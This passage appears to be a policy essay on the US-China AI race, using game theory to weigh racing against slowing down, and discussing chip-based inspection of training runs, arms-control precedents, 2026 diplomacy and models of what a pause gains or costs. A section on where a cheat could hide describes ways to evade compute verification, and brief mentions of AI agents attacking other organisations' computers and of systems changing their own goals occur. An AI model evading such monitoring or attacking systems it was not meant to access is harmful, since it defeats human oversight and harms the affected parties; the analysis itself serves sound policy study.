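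In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger was less concerned with who would win the race than with the danger that people would come to depend on machines whose reasoning nobody could explain. A talk about a program that played Go had alarmed him. He asked for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to develop a national vision, and pointed out that other countries had already made AI a national project. He wanted the US to think more carefully about AI, but a reader worried about China could easily conclude that the country should develop it faster.

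Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about that kind of reading in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), arguing that talk of a race can help create one. A government that believes it is in a race has less patience for safety work and for cooperation with its supposed enemy, and its rival sees this and responds in kind. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead.

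In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent than the commission presumably intended. Many of the physicists who built the American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first, but the work continued after Allied investigators had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

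### Two games

Suppose two states each choose whether to slow down or race. Each number in the table is the payoff to the state whose choice is on the left.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Racing is better for each state whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, racing yields 5 instead of 4, and if the rival races, racing yields 2 instead of 0. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had slowed down. Promises alone don't help, because a state that believes its rival's promise to slow down still does best by breaking its own.

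Now change one number, so that racing against a slow rival is worth 3 instead of 5.

| Assurance game | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A state now prefers to slow down if its rival does, but it still prefers to race if its rival races. If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 - *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Slowing is therefore the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds.

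Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about race rhetoric matters most in an assurance game, where each state will slow down if it is confident enough that the other will too. If hostile speeches reduce that confidence from 70% to 60%, two states that would have slowed down will race instead, even though their aims haven't changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches make no difference because both states would race anyway.

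A state could gain less by winning alone than by slowing down together with its rival, usually because it might lose control of the AI it builds. Suppose that winning is worth 5 if the AI stays under control and nothing if it doesn't. A 20% chance of losing control reduces the expected value of winning to 4, and a 40% chance reduces it to 3. Two governments with the same ambitions can therefore be playing different games because they disagree about the danger.

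A state also needs less trust to justify slowing down when the race is more dangerous. If the payoff when both sides race falls from 2 to 1 and the rest of the assurance game stays the same, slowing down is the better choice once *p* is above one half.

### Which game fits the United States and China?

States that distrust each other race in both games, so the fact that both countries are racing doesn't show which one they are in. Their leaders' statements are only slightly more helpful. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying it would let China catch up, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. This assumes that China would not slow down too, which would be a good reason to race in either game. But he also said that the United States was leading and "I want to keep it that way", which suggests that he values the lead for its own sake.

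Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Chip sales give this view some support. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips. The H200 is a second-tier chip, but it is the most advanced one they can buy with an American licence, and a country desperate to build superintelligence first would presumably buy every good chip it could get. However, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent attributes the low orders to China's effort to build up its own chip industry, which could be preparation for a longer race.

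The two countries may also have different payoffs. If both stopped where they are now, the United States would keep its lead and China would stay behind. China might then value a mutual slowdown at 2.5 rather than 4, and would prefer to race even in the second table. If one state always prefers to race, its rival does better by racing too, so neither slows down. An agreement might therefore have to offer the trailing state something else it wants, such as better access to chips.

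A state's reason to race depends largely on how much it would gain by winning. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence with no gaps, and so make the enemy's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives a lasting advantage. If Fearon and the others are right, the 5 in the first table is too high, and a government may be risking a great deal for a temporary lead.

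Even an unjustified fear of being disarmed could make a government quick to strike in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might go to war, each believing it was ahead. They also worry that a state losing ground might let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union partly automated its launch system, known as "dead hand". Racing creates these dangers even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

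Neither Trump nor Xi Jinping probably currently sees the danger of losing control of AI as large enough to change the incentive to race. In November Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", with some bad elements. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but leading Chinese advisers oppose a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came before everything else, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. If those turn out to be the most capable systems, his position is closer to that of American advocates of a slowdown than it sounds.

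### What could inspectors check?

Inspection can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the two states in the first table agree to slow down, and an honest state has probability *d* of catching a cheat in time. If it catches the cheat, it starts racing again and both get 2. If it doesn't, the cheat gets 5 and the honest state gets 0. Cheating an honest rival is then worth 5 - 3*d* on average, and being honest with a cheat is worth 2*d*.

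| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Payoff from cheating an honest rival | Payoff from honesty with a cheat | Honesty pays if the rival's chance of being honest is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 | Honesty never pays |
| 50% | 3.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 22% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 11% |

If the chance of detection is above one-third, a state expects less from cheating an honest rival than the payoff of 4 that each gets from keeping the agreement. Losing the head start is enough to deter cheating, so no one needs to punish it. But the honest state has to find out early, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

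Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make good ones. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest details. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where the buyer says it is.

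They could do some of this from a distance. Suppose a chip contains a secret key that nobody can copy, and uses it to answer a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within four milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Real networks are slower, so this gives only an upper limit on the distance, but it could still show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore has not moved to Beijing.

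Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site with 100,000 chips might use about 140 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment, the power lines and the construction work that comes before them.

Inspectors can also count chips to work out how large a training run is possible. A 2023 US executive order, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report runs of more than 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size would take one chip about 7,900 years, 1,000 chips nearly eight years, and 100,000 chips about a month. Inspectors who know that a site has only 1,000 such chips therefore know that it can't complete the run within a year, even if they can't see what the chips are being used for.

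At larger sites, inspectors would have to learn more about how the owners were using the chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to check this without handing over the model:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is working on, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show how it produced the model in the record.
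3. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that the developer can account for every record on them.
4. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Sampling makes inspection much easier than it sounds. If a cheat uses 1% of the chips in a data centre for a secret run, inspectors who pick 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of including at least one used in that run. The required sample is nearly the same for a site with a million chips as for one with 30,000. If the cheat uses only 0.1% of the chips, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance of detection. Shavit admits that parts of the scheme still need research, including how a developer would prove how it trained a model.

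### Where could a cheat hide?

The most serious weakness is that the same chips achieve more every year, because researchers keep finding training methods that need less computation to reach a given level of ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

At that rate, the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls to one sixty-fourth after four years. The 1,000 chips that would have needed nearly eight years could then do it in about 45 days, and they would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors could respond by lowering the permitted size of a training run every year, but they would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, and the rule would begin to affect universities and ordinary businesses. An agreement based on counting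 chips would therefore work best for a few years, unless the two sides also found a way to slow research on algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

A cheat could also spread a training run over many buildings. This used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but researchers have developed methods that need far less communication. Inspectors would miss such a run if they looked only for giant data centres, but would catch it if they had a complete register of chips and nobody had removed chips from the register.

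The United States already struggles to keep track of the chips it exports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Smuggling is hard to detect because most chips already sold have no built-in location check. New chips could have one, and the old ones will wear out or become obsolete, so a register of chips would probably become more reliable with time.

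Inspectors could know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries over the internet, which is why the US Commerce Department restricted remote access in November. Inspectors would therefore have to check data centres' customers as well as the buildings. They would also have trouble telling training from ordinary use, because a model may attempt millions of tasks during reinforcement learning, and this can look much like serving paying customers.

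Finally, each side would worry about what the inspectors learned. A visit could reveal trade secrets or military work, and the other side could use a list of data centres to choose targets for an attack. Shavit's scheme reduces this risk by keeping the model and its training data confidential, but both governments would have to trust the equipment that did the checking, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it.

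American export controls may slow China down now but make a later agreement harder to verify, because they encourage China to build chip factories that outsiders can't monitor. According to Gulf News, Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. Washington can count the chips Nvidia sells, but not the ones Huawei makes for Chinese customers.

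### What arms control has and hasn't achieved

Enemies have kept agreements that they could check. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers each had. They chose to limit launchers partly because each side could count the other's by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In a 1987 treaty they agreed to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile factories for 13 years.

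The 1972 US-Soviet agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Both sides kept fitting missiles with several warheads, so their arsenals grew while they stayed within the limits. Similarly, if an agreement limited chips but not algorithms, states could keep making their AI systems more capable by improving the algorithms.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, shows what can happen without inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, with one side racing because the other had stopped. However, some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were still working in secret. If that belief was sincere, they may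 have been in an assurance game, willing to stop but not confident that the Americans had.

Inspections can also miss a project in a place that inspectors visit regularly. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. After the war they discovered a secret weapons programme, some of it at a research centre they had been inspecting. The agency then sought broader powers to look for undeclared work. Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would need similar powers from the start, because a hidden data centre is a greater danger than a falsified record at a known one.

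These precedents are least useful for judging whether states can restrain a technology their companies sell to everyone. Enriched uranium has few civilian uses, and ordinary businesses don't need long-range missiles. But the chips that train a frontier model can also forecast the weather or recommend films, so governments can't simply ban them. Most arms agreements also limited weapons that both sides already had, whereas a slowdown would prevent both from building something new and possibly very profitable.

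The 1987 treaty also took a long time to negotiate, with talks beginning in 1981. If AI negotiations took six years, and algorithms improved at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given ability would fall to about 1/500 of its starting level before anybody signed. Negotiators could save time by agreeing on inspection methods first and limits later. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help to monitor agreements, though each side would then need to trust the AI.

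### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States has tried to slow China's AI development rather than its own. It first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, citing national security, and has repeatedly tightened the rules. A November rule on remote access also increased scrutiny of exports to several other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The latest restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the policy by saying that an American lead was the best protection against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

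When Amodei and other American executives called for a slower pace in September, Beijing called it "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported. Amodei's essay also said that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous for the world, so Beijing could reasonably read it as asking China to slow down while it was behind. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain" with its export controls. China has also proposed its own export controls on AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data.

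The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States in September (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

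An incident channel is a modest but sensible measure. In July, Hugging Face did not know for several days whose AI agents had attacked it. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company, China might mistake this for a US government attack. A direct channel would let Washington explain before China retaliated. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It reduced the risk of accidental war but did not limit how many missiles either side built.

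Bessent described the AI dialogue's purpose similarly on 10 November, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could help a later agreement, because limiting dangerous abilities requires both sides to measure them in the same way. On 12 November, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily complained in *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports.

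It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, said that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described it as planned and suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

States may find it easier to agree on rules for releasing AI models than on limits to how fast they develop them. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, opposed slowing down at the request of powerful people with interests of their own, but supported safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. American executives have asked for similar measures. A state could accept such standards without believing that its rival will slow down, since a model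 that breaks into computers it was not meant to access is a problem for its own country too. Strict tests would also take time, so they might slow both sides a little even if neither called it a slowdown.

Trump's position is unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at a summit in Shenzhen in November. That same week, according to Mint, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant rules that each country would write for itself. Those would need no foreign inspectors, but they would give neither country much reason to trust that the other was holding back.

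### Human control of weapons

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without human involvement. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. China's account says that AI should stay under human control but doesn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding that people should make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

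TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding. Monitoring it would be even harder than monitoring training runs, because a drone looks the same from outside whether a person approves each strike or its software decides alone, and an army could switch from one to the other with an update. A person can also approve strikes without scrutinizing them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Uber's safety operator in Tempe stopped paying attention even though her job was much easier than theirs.

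The ban requested in the 2015 letter still doesn't exist. On 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention under which the countries met has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block the result.

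## What would slowing down gain, and what would it cost?

Slowing down would give people more time to make AI safe, but everyone would wait longer for whatever good AI can do. If AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, even a small cut in that risk would justify a year's delay, but if the risk is tiny, the delay probably isn't worth it. Much depends on how far a year of safety research would reduce that risk, which nobody has measured.

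Most of the arguments apply both to a pause and to pacing, which holds down the rate of capability gains without a halt.

### The argument for slowing down

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he calls the basic case obvious: "Safety progress takes time." Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

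1. Safety work takes time that money cannot fully replace.
2. AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to make it safe.
3. Some failures cannot be undone.
4. People would use the extra time well.

Money can buy more researchers and computers, but some work has to happen in sequence because nobody can study how an AI system behaves before it exists. Gan includes this limit in his model of the race between companies. Under his assumptions, which are not based on measurement, a developer that moved all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, would learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

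People who expect AI to do most of the safety research deny that this research needs much time, and they have some evidence. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. If AI can do safety research this quickly, slowing AI development also slows the work that would make it safe. But the same models speed up capability research, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question which kind of research gains more.

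It is also hard to test whether safety is falling behind. METR's time horizons measure one kind of capability, but safety has no comparable measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. Fist and Khan agree that developers are rapidly automating their research, but find the evidence unclear on how much this speeds up progress. LeCun thought in 2019 that designers would add safeguards as problems appeared, in which case safety need not fall behind.

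LeCun assumed that people could still correct their mistakes. Where they can, it may be better to let developers go ahead and make them pay for any damage. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, the economist Gans (2024) finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many of the cases he models. But paying for damage can't restore control once people have lost it.

Critics raise the most varied objections to the premise that people would use the time well. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Regulators might add paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security might move the work into military laboratories. Advocates of a pause might lose credibility if no catastrophe occurred. Others fear that a rival would use the time to catch up.

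Extra time does no good by itself. Gan separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. If developers learn nothing in those months, each step is just as dangerous, and people are exposed to the existing models for longer.

### Changing the order of inventions

Slowing all technology would be a crude way to gain time, because it would also delay inventions that protect people from dangerous ones. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he called differential technological development. He thought that people probably couldn't stop a technology with great commercial value, but could influence how soon different technologies arrived. In biology, for example, he wanted faster work on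 vaccines, sensors and protective equipment, and slower work on anything useful for making weapons.

Suppose a tool for designing viruses will arrive in 2030 and a system for making vaccines within days will arrive in 2033, leaving people exposed for three years. Delaying both by two years would still leave people exposed for three years. But delaying the tool by one year and bringing the vaccine system forward by two would eliminate the exposure, because both would arrive in 2031.

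For AI, this would mean putting money and talent into safety research while holding back more capable models. But some research makes models both safer and more capable. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers made them much better at following instructions, and also helped turn them into the products that started the current AI race.

Bostrom's principle doesn't always favour slower AI. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that it might be better for superintelligence to arrive before some other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. A safe superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology, but developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safe.

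The protective half of the idea is easier to carry out because no rival has to agree to it. The Institute for Progress has published proposals for defending against biological threats, and *Biosecurity state capacity*, by one of its staff, reproduces them. Better defences would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless, because they would also help against natural pandemics.

### What a year's delay costs

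Zuckerberg complained in 2017 that delaying AI would lead to deaths. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population.

Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all these deaths by curing disease and ageing, while an unsafe one would kill everybody. Let *p* be the chance of that catastrophe if developers go ahead now, and count only the people alive today:

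1. If developers go ahead now, each person survives with probability 1 - *p*.
2. If they wait a year, 99.25% of people live to see the launch, and the chance of catastrophe has fallen by some amount *d*. Each person's chance of surviving is then 0.9925 × (1 - *p* + *d*).
3. Waiting gives people the better chance if *d* is more than about 0.75% of (1 - *p*).

| Chance of catastrophe now | Fall that justifies a year's delay, in percentage points | Share of the risk that the year has to remove |
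|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 | 74% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 6.8% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.75% |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should want the delay only if a year's work would remove about three-quarters of it, while for someone who puts it at 10%, removing about one-fifteenth is enough. Two people with the same values can therefore reach opposite conclusions about slowing down only because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

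People who think the danger is large usually expect a one-year pause to reduce it by far more than the break-even amount in the table. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, strict safety rules, which Gan represents as a 12-month pause, reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. With a starting risk of 75%, the pause breaks even if it lowers that risk by about 0.19 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile even if the project had overestimated its effect a hundredfold. But both percentages are one group's judgement, and a sceptic who starts from 1% has no reason to accept either.

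The calculation also overstates what people would lose by waiting. Even a perfect drug takes years to test, manufacture and distribute. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a pause, so people would lose only what the next models would have added. If the delayed AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths, the risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay would also fall to a tenth of the original figure, or about 0.07 percentage points at a risk of 10%. But the calculation also leaves out illness and poverty, which a delay would prolong.

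### If future generations count

The answer changes greatly if people not yet born also matter. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a spacefaring civilisation could support a vast number of people, so every year of delay means that many of them never live. But such a civilisation might last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny part of the future that extinction would lose entirely. He calculated that, for someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

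The same conclusion holds for a much shorter future. If humanity flourishes for another million years after surviving AI, a year's delay loses a millionth of that future. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces *p* by more than a millionth of (1 - *p*). At a risk of 10%, the reduction must exceed 0.00009 percentage points, a threshold 7,500 times lower than when only living people count.

Even so, waiting indefinitely could be a mistake, because other disasters could happen in the meantime. If war or disease has a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, and a safe superintelligence would prevent it, a year of waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.1% of (1 - *p*). Binder (2021) studied this kind of trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

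A pause might also never end. If a temporary ban has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and humanity would then lose most of its potential future, the pause has to reduce *p* by about 1% of (1 - *p*) to compensate. That is a larger reduction than would be needed if only people alive today counted. Anyone who cares about the distant future therefore has a strong reason to want a pause with a definite way to end it.

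### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In 2026 Bostrom returned to the question from a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people count. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With a safe one, they would always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and would live about 1,400 years on average. Building it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

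That figure compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Developers could also delay until it is safer to build, so Bostrom next assumed that safety work removes a fixed share of the risk each year. The table gives some of the waits that maximise life expectancy under this assumption. Its last column, derived from his formula, shows how far the risk has to fall before further waiting stops being worthwhile.

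| Share of the risk removed each year | Best wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

If the risk is already below the figure in the last column, launching at once is the best choice in the model. Slow safety progress can favour an early launch, because people would die while waiting for very little improvement. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the work is soon done. The wait is longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is moderately fast.

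The results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, the highest risk at which Bostrom's calculation favors going ahead would fall from 97% to 33%. With an initial risk of 20% and safety work that removes 10% of it each year, the best wait under his formula would lengthen from eight months to nearly 11 years.

His death rate also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He uses 2.5% a year, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is about 0.75%, since much of the world's population is young. It will rise as today's people age, so 2.5% is more reasonable for a delay of several decades than for one year.

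In Bostrom's own tests of other changes to the model, the best wait gets longer if people care 3% less about each further year into the future, because a distant gain of several centuries then matters less. With a risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once again.

People of different ages should also prefer different launch dates. An 85-year-old may not live through a five-year delay, while a healthy teenager probably will and can benefit from the extra safety. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose.

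In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström rejects *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of the paper expected people to quote it as general support for acceleration, although the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The analysis does show that the number of lives lost by waiting belongs in the argument, but not that a 97% risk is acceptable, since that depends on ignoring future people, treating a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40, and leaving out the option of waiting.

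### What the economic models find

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for getting richer. In his simple model, AI makes consumption (what people can buy and use) grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of extinction. The results here are from the 2023 working paper, in which he calls his risk figures "completely made up".

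He starts from the value Americans seem to put on staying alive, about $250,000 for a year of life, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because another car or holiday adds less to a life that is already comfortable. They should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is ten if growth is 10% and the risk is 1%.

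How soon it gets there depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Economists measure this with a number called gamma:

| Gamma | Yearly risk | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loses its appeal slowly) | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 (loses its appeal fast) | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |
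| Any of these | 2% | 0 | Today's | 0% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the limit is five. The multiple is already six, so people should not use the AI at all. A small change in the yearly risk, which nobody knows, can therefore change the recommendation from 40 years of rapid growth to an immediate stop. When gamma is 2 or more, even infinite wealth doesn't justify much risk, because there is an upper limit to how good consumption can make a life.

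Jones finds an important exception when AI also helps people live longer. They may then reasonably accept much larger risks, because they are weighing lives against lives rather than against money. Bostrom assumes enormous gains in lifespan, which is why he accepts much more risk than Jones does when the only gain is money.

In Jones's simple model, AI never gets safer, so waiting gains nothing. Tom Houlden extended the model so that a pause could reduce the risk. In August 2025, after correcting an error in his code, he reported that a pause is the best choice for some settings of the extended model.

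Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, people learn about the dangers over time, and Jones notes that delay can be best when the harm is partly irreversible. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. An economy that tries AI in a few industries can learn from the results before every bank and hospital depends on it.

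They also find that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Rapid improvement then increases the possible damage, which makes it more valuable to find out whether the technology is safe before using it everywhere. Companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A rule that treats every industry the same helps, but usually isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best result could come from a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular industries.

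This argument supports slower use of AI but doesn't directly support a halt to training new models. A company that refuses to sell a model can still face the risk that agents using it attack other people's computers, as happened to OpenAI in July.

### Would a pause lead to a bigger jump?

During a pause, chips and training methods would keep improving. The first developer to train a model afterwards could use all these improvements at once. People worried about this call the unused potential an overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to models of intermediate strength.

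Suppose the computing power behind the largest models grows fivefold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate. After a two-year pause, a developer could use 25 times as much as before. If better methods also halve the computation needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they multiply that gain by eight, for a 200-fold jump in total. Without the pause, developers would have made the same gain in two yearly steps of about 14-fold each, and could have studied the model in between.

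However, computing power has grown this fast because companies spend heavily on it, expecting to sell better models. A pause would give them less reason to buy chips. If computing power only doubled each year and methods improved half as fast, the jump after a two-year pause would be about 11-fold, smaller than the jump in a normal year.

This reply is more convincing for a long pause than for a short one. A company that expected to resume training in six months would keep building its data centres, and might build them faster to be ready. But a short pause leaves less time for an overhang to build up. Regulators could reduce the danger further by limiting how much computing power the first models after the pause could use, so that developers took the same steps later instead of skipping them. But regulators would have to enforce that limit when developers were most eager to catch up.

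Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how growth in computing power could make a delay safer. In his model, a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety.

Gan also considers a government that promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no capability by more than a year. In his example, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without safety work, so developers need to halve the danger nearly six times. If they put all their computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17. They have at most 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 of permitted delay. The government can therefore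 keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes.

That is a minimum, and any real plan needs somewhat more. In one version that succeeds, the developer works only on safety at first and then repeats its original schedule. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but they get nothing in the first two, which few companies or governments would accept. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another plan needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers lose about 4%. These numbers illustrate the trade-off, but a government can't use them to judge whether its own promises are realistic.

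### Is time worth more early or late?

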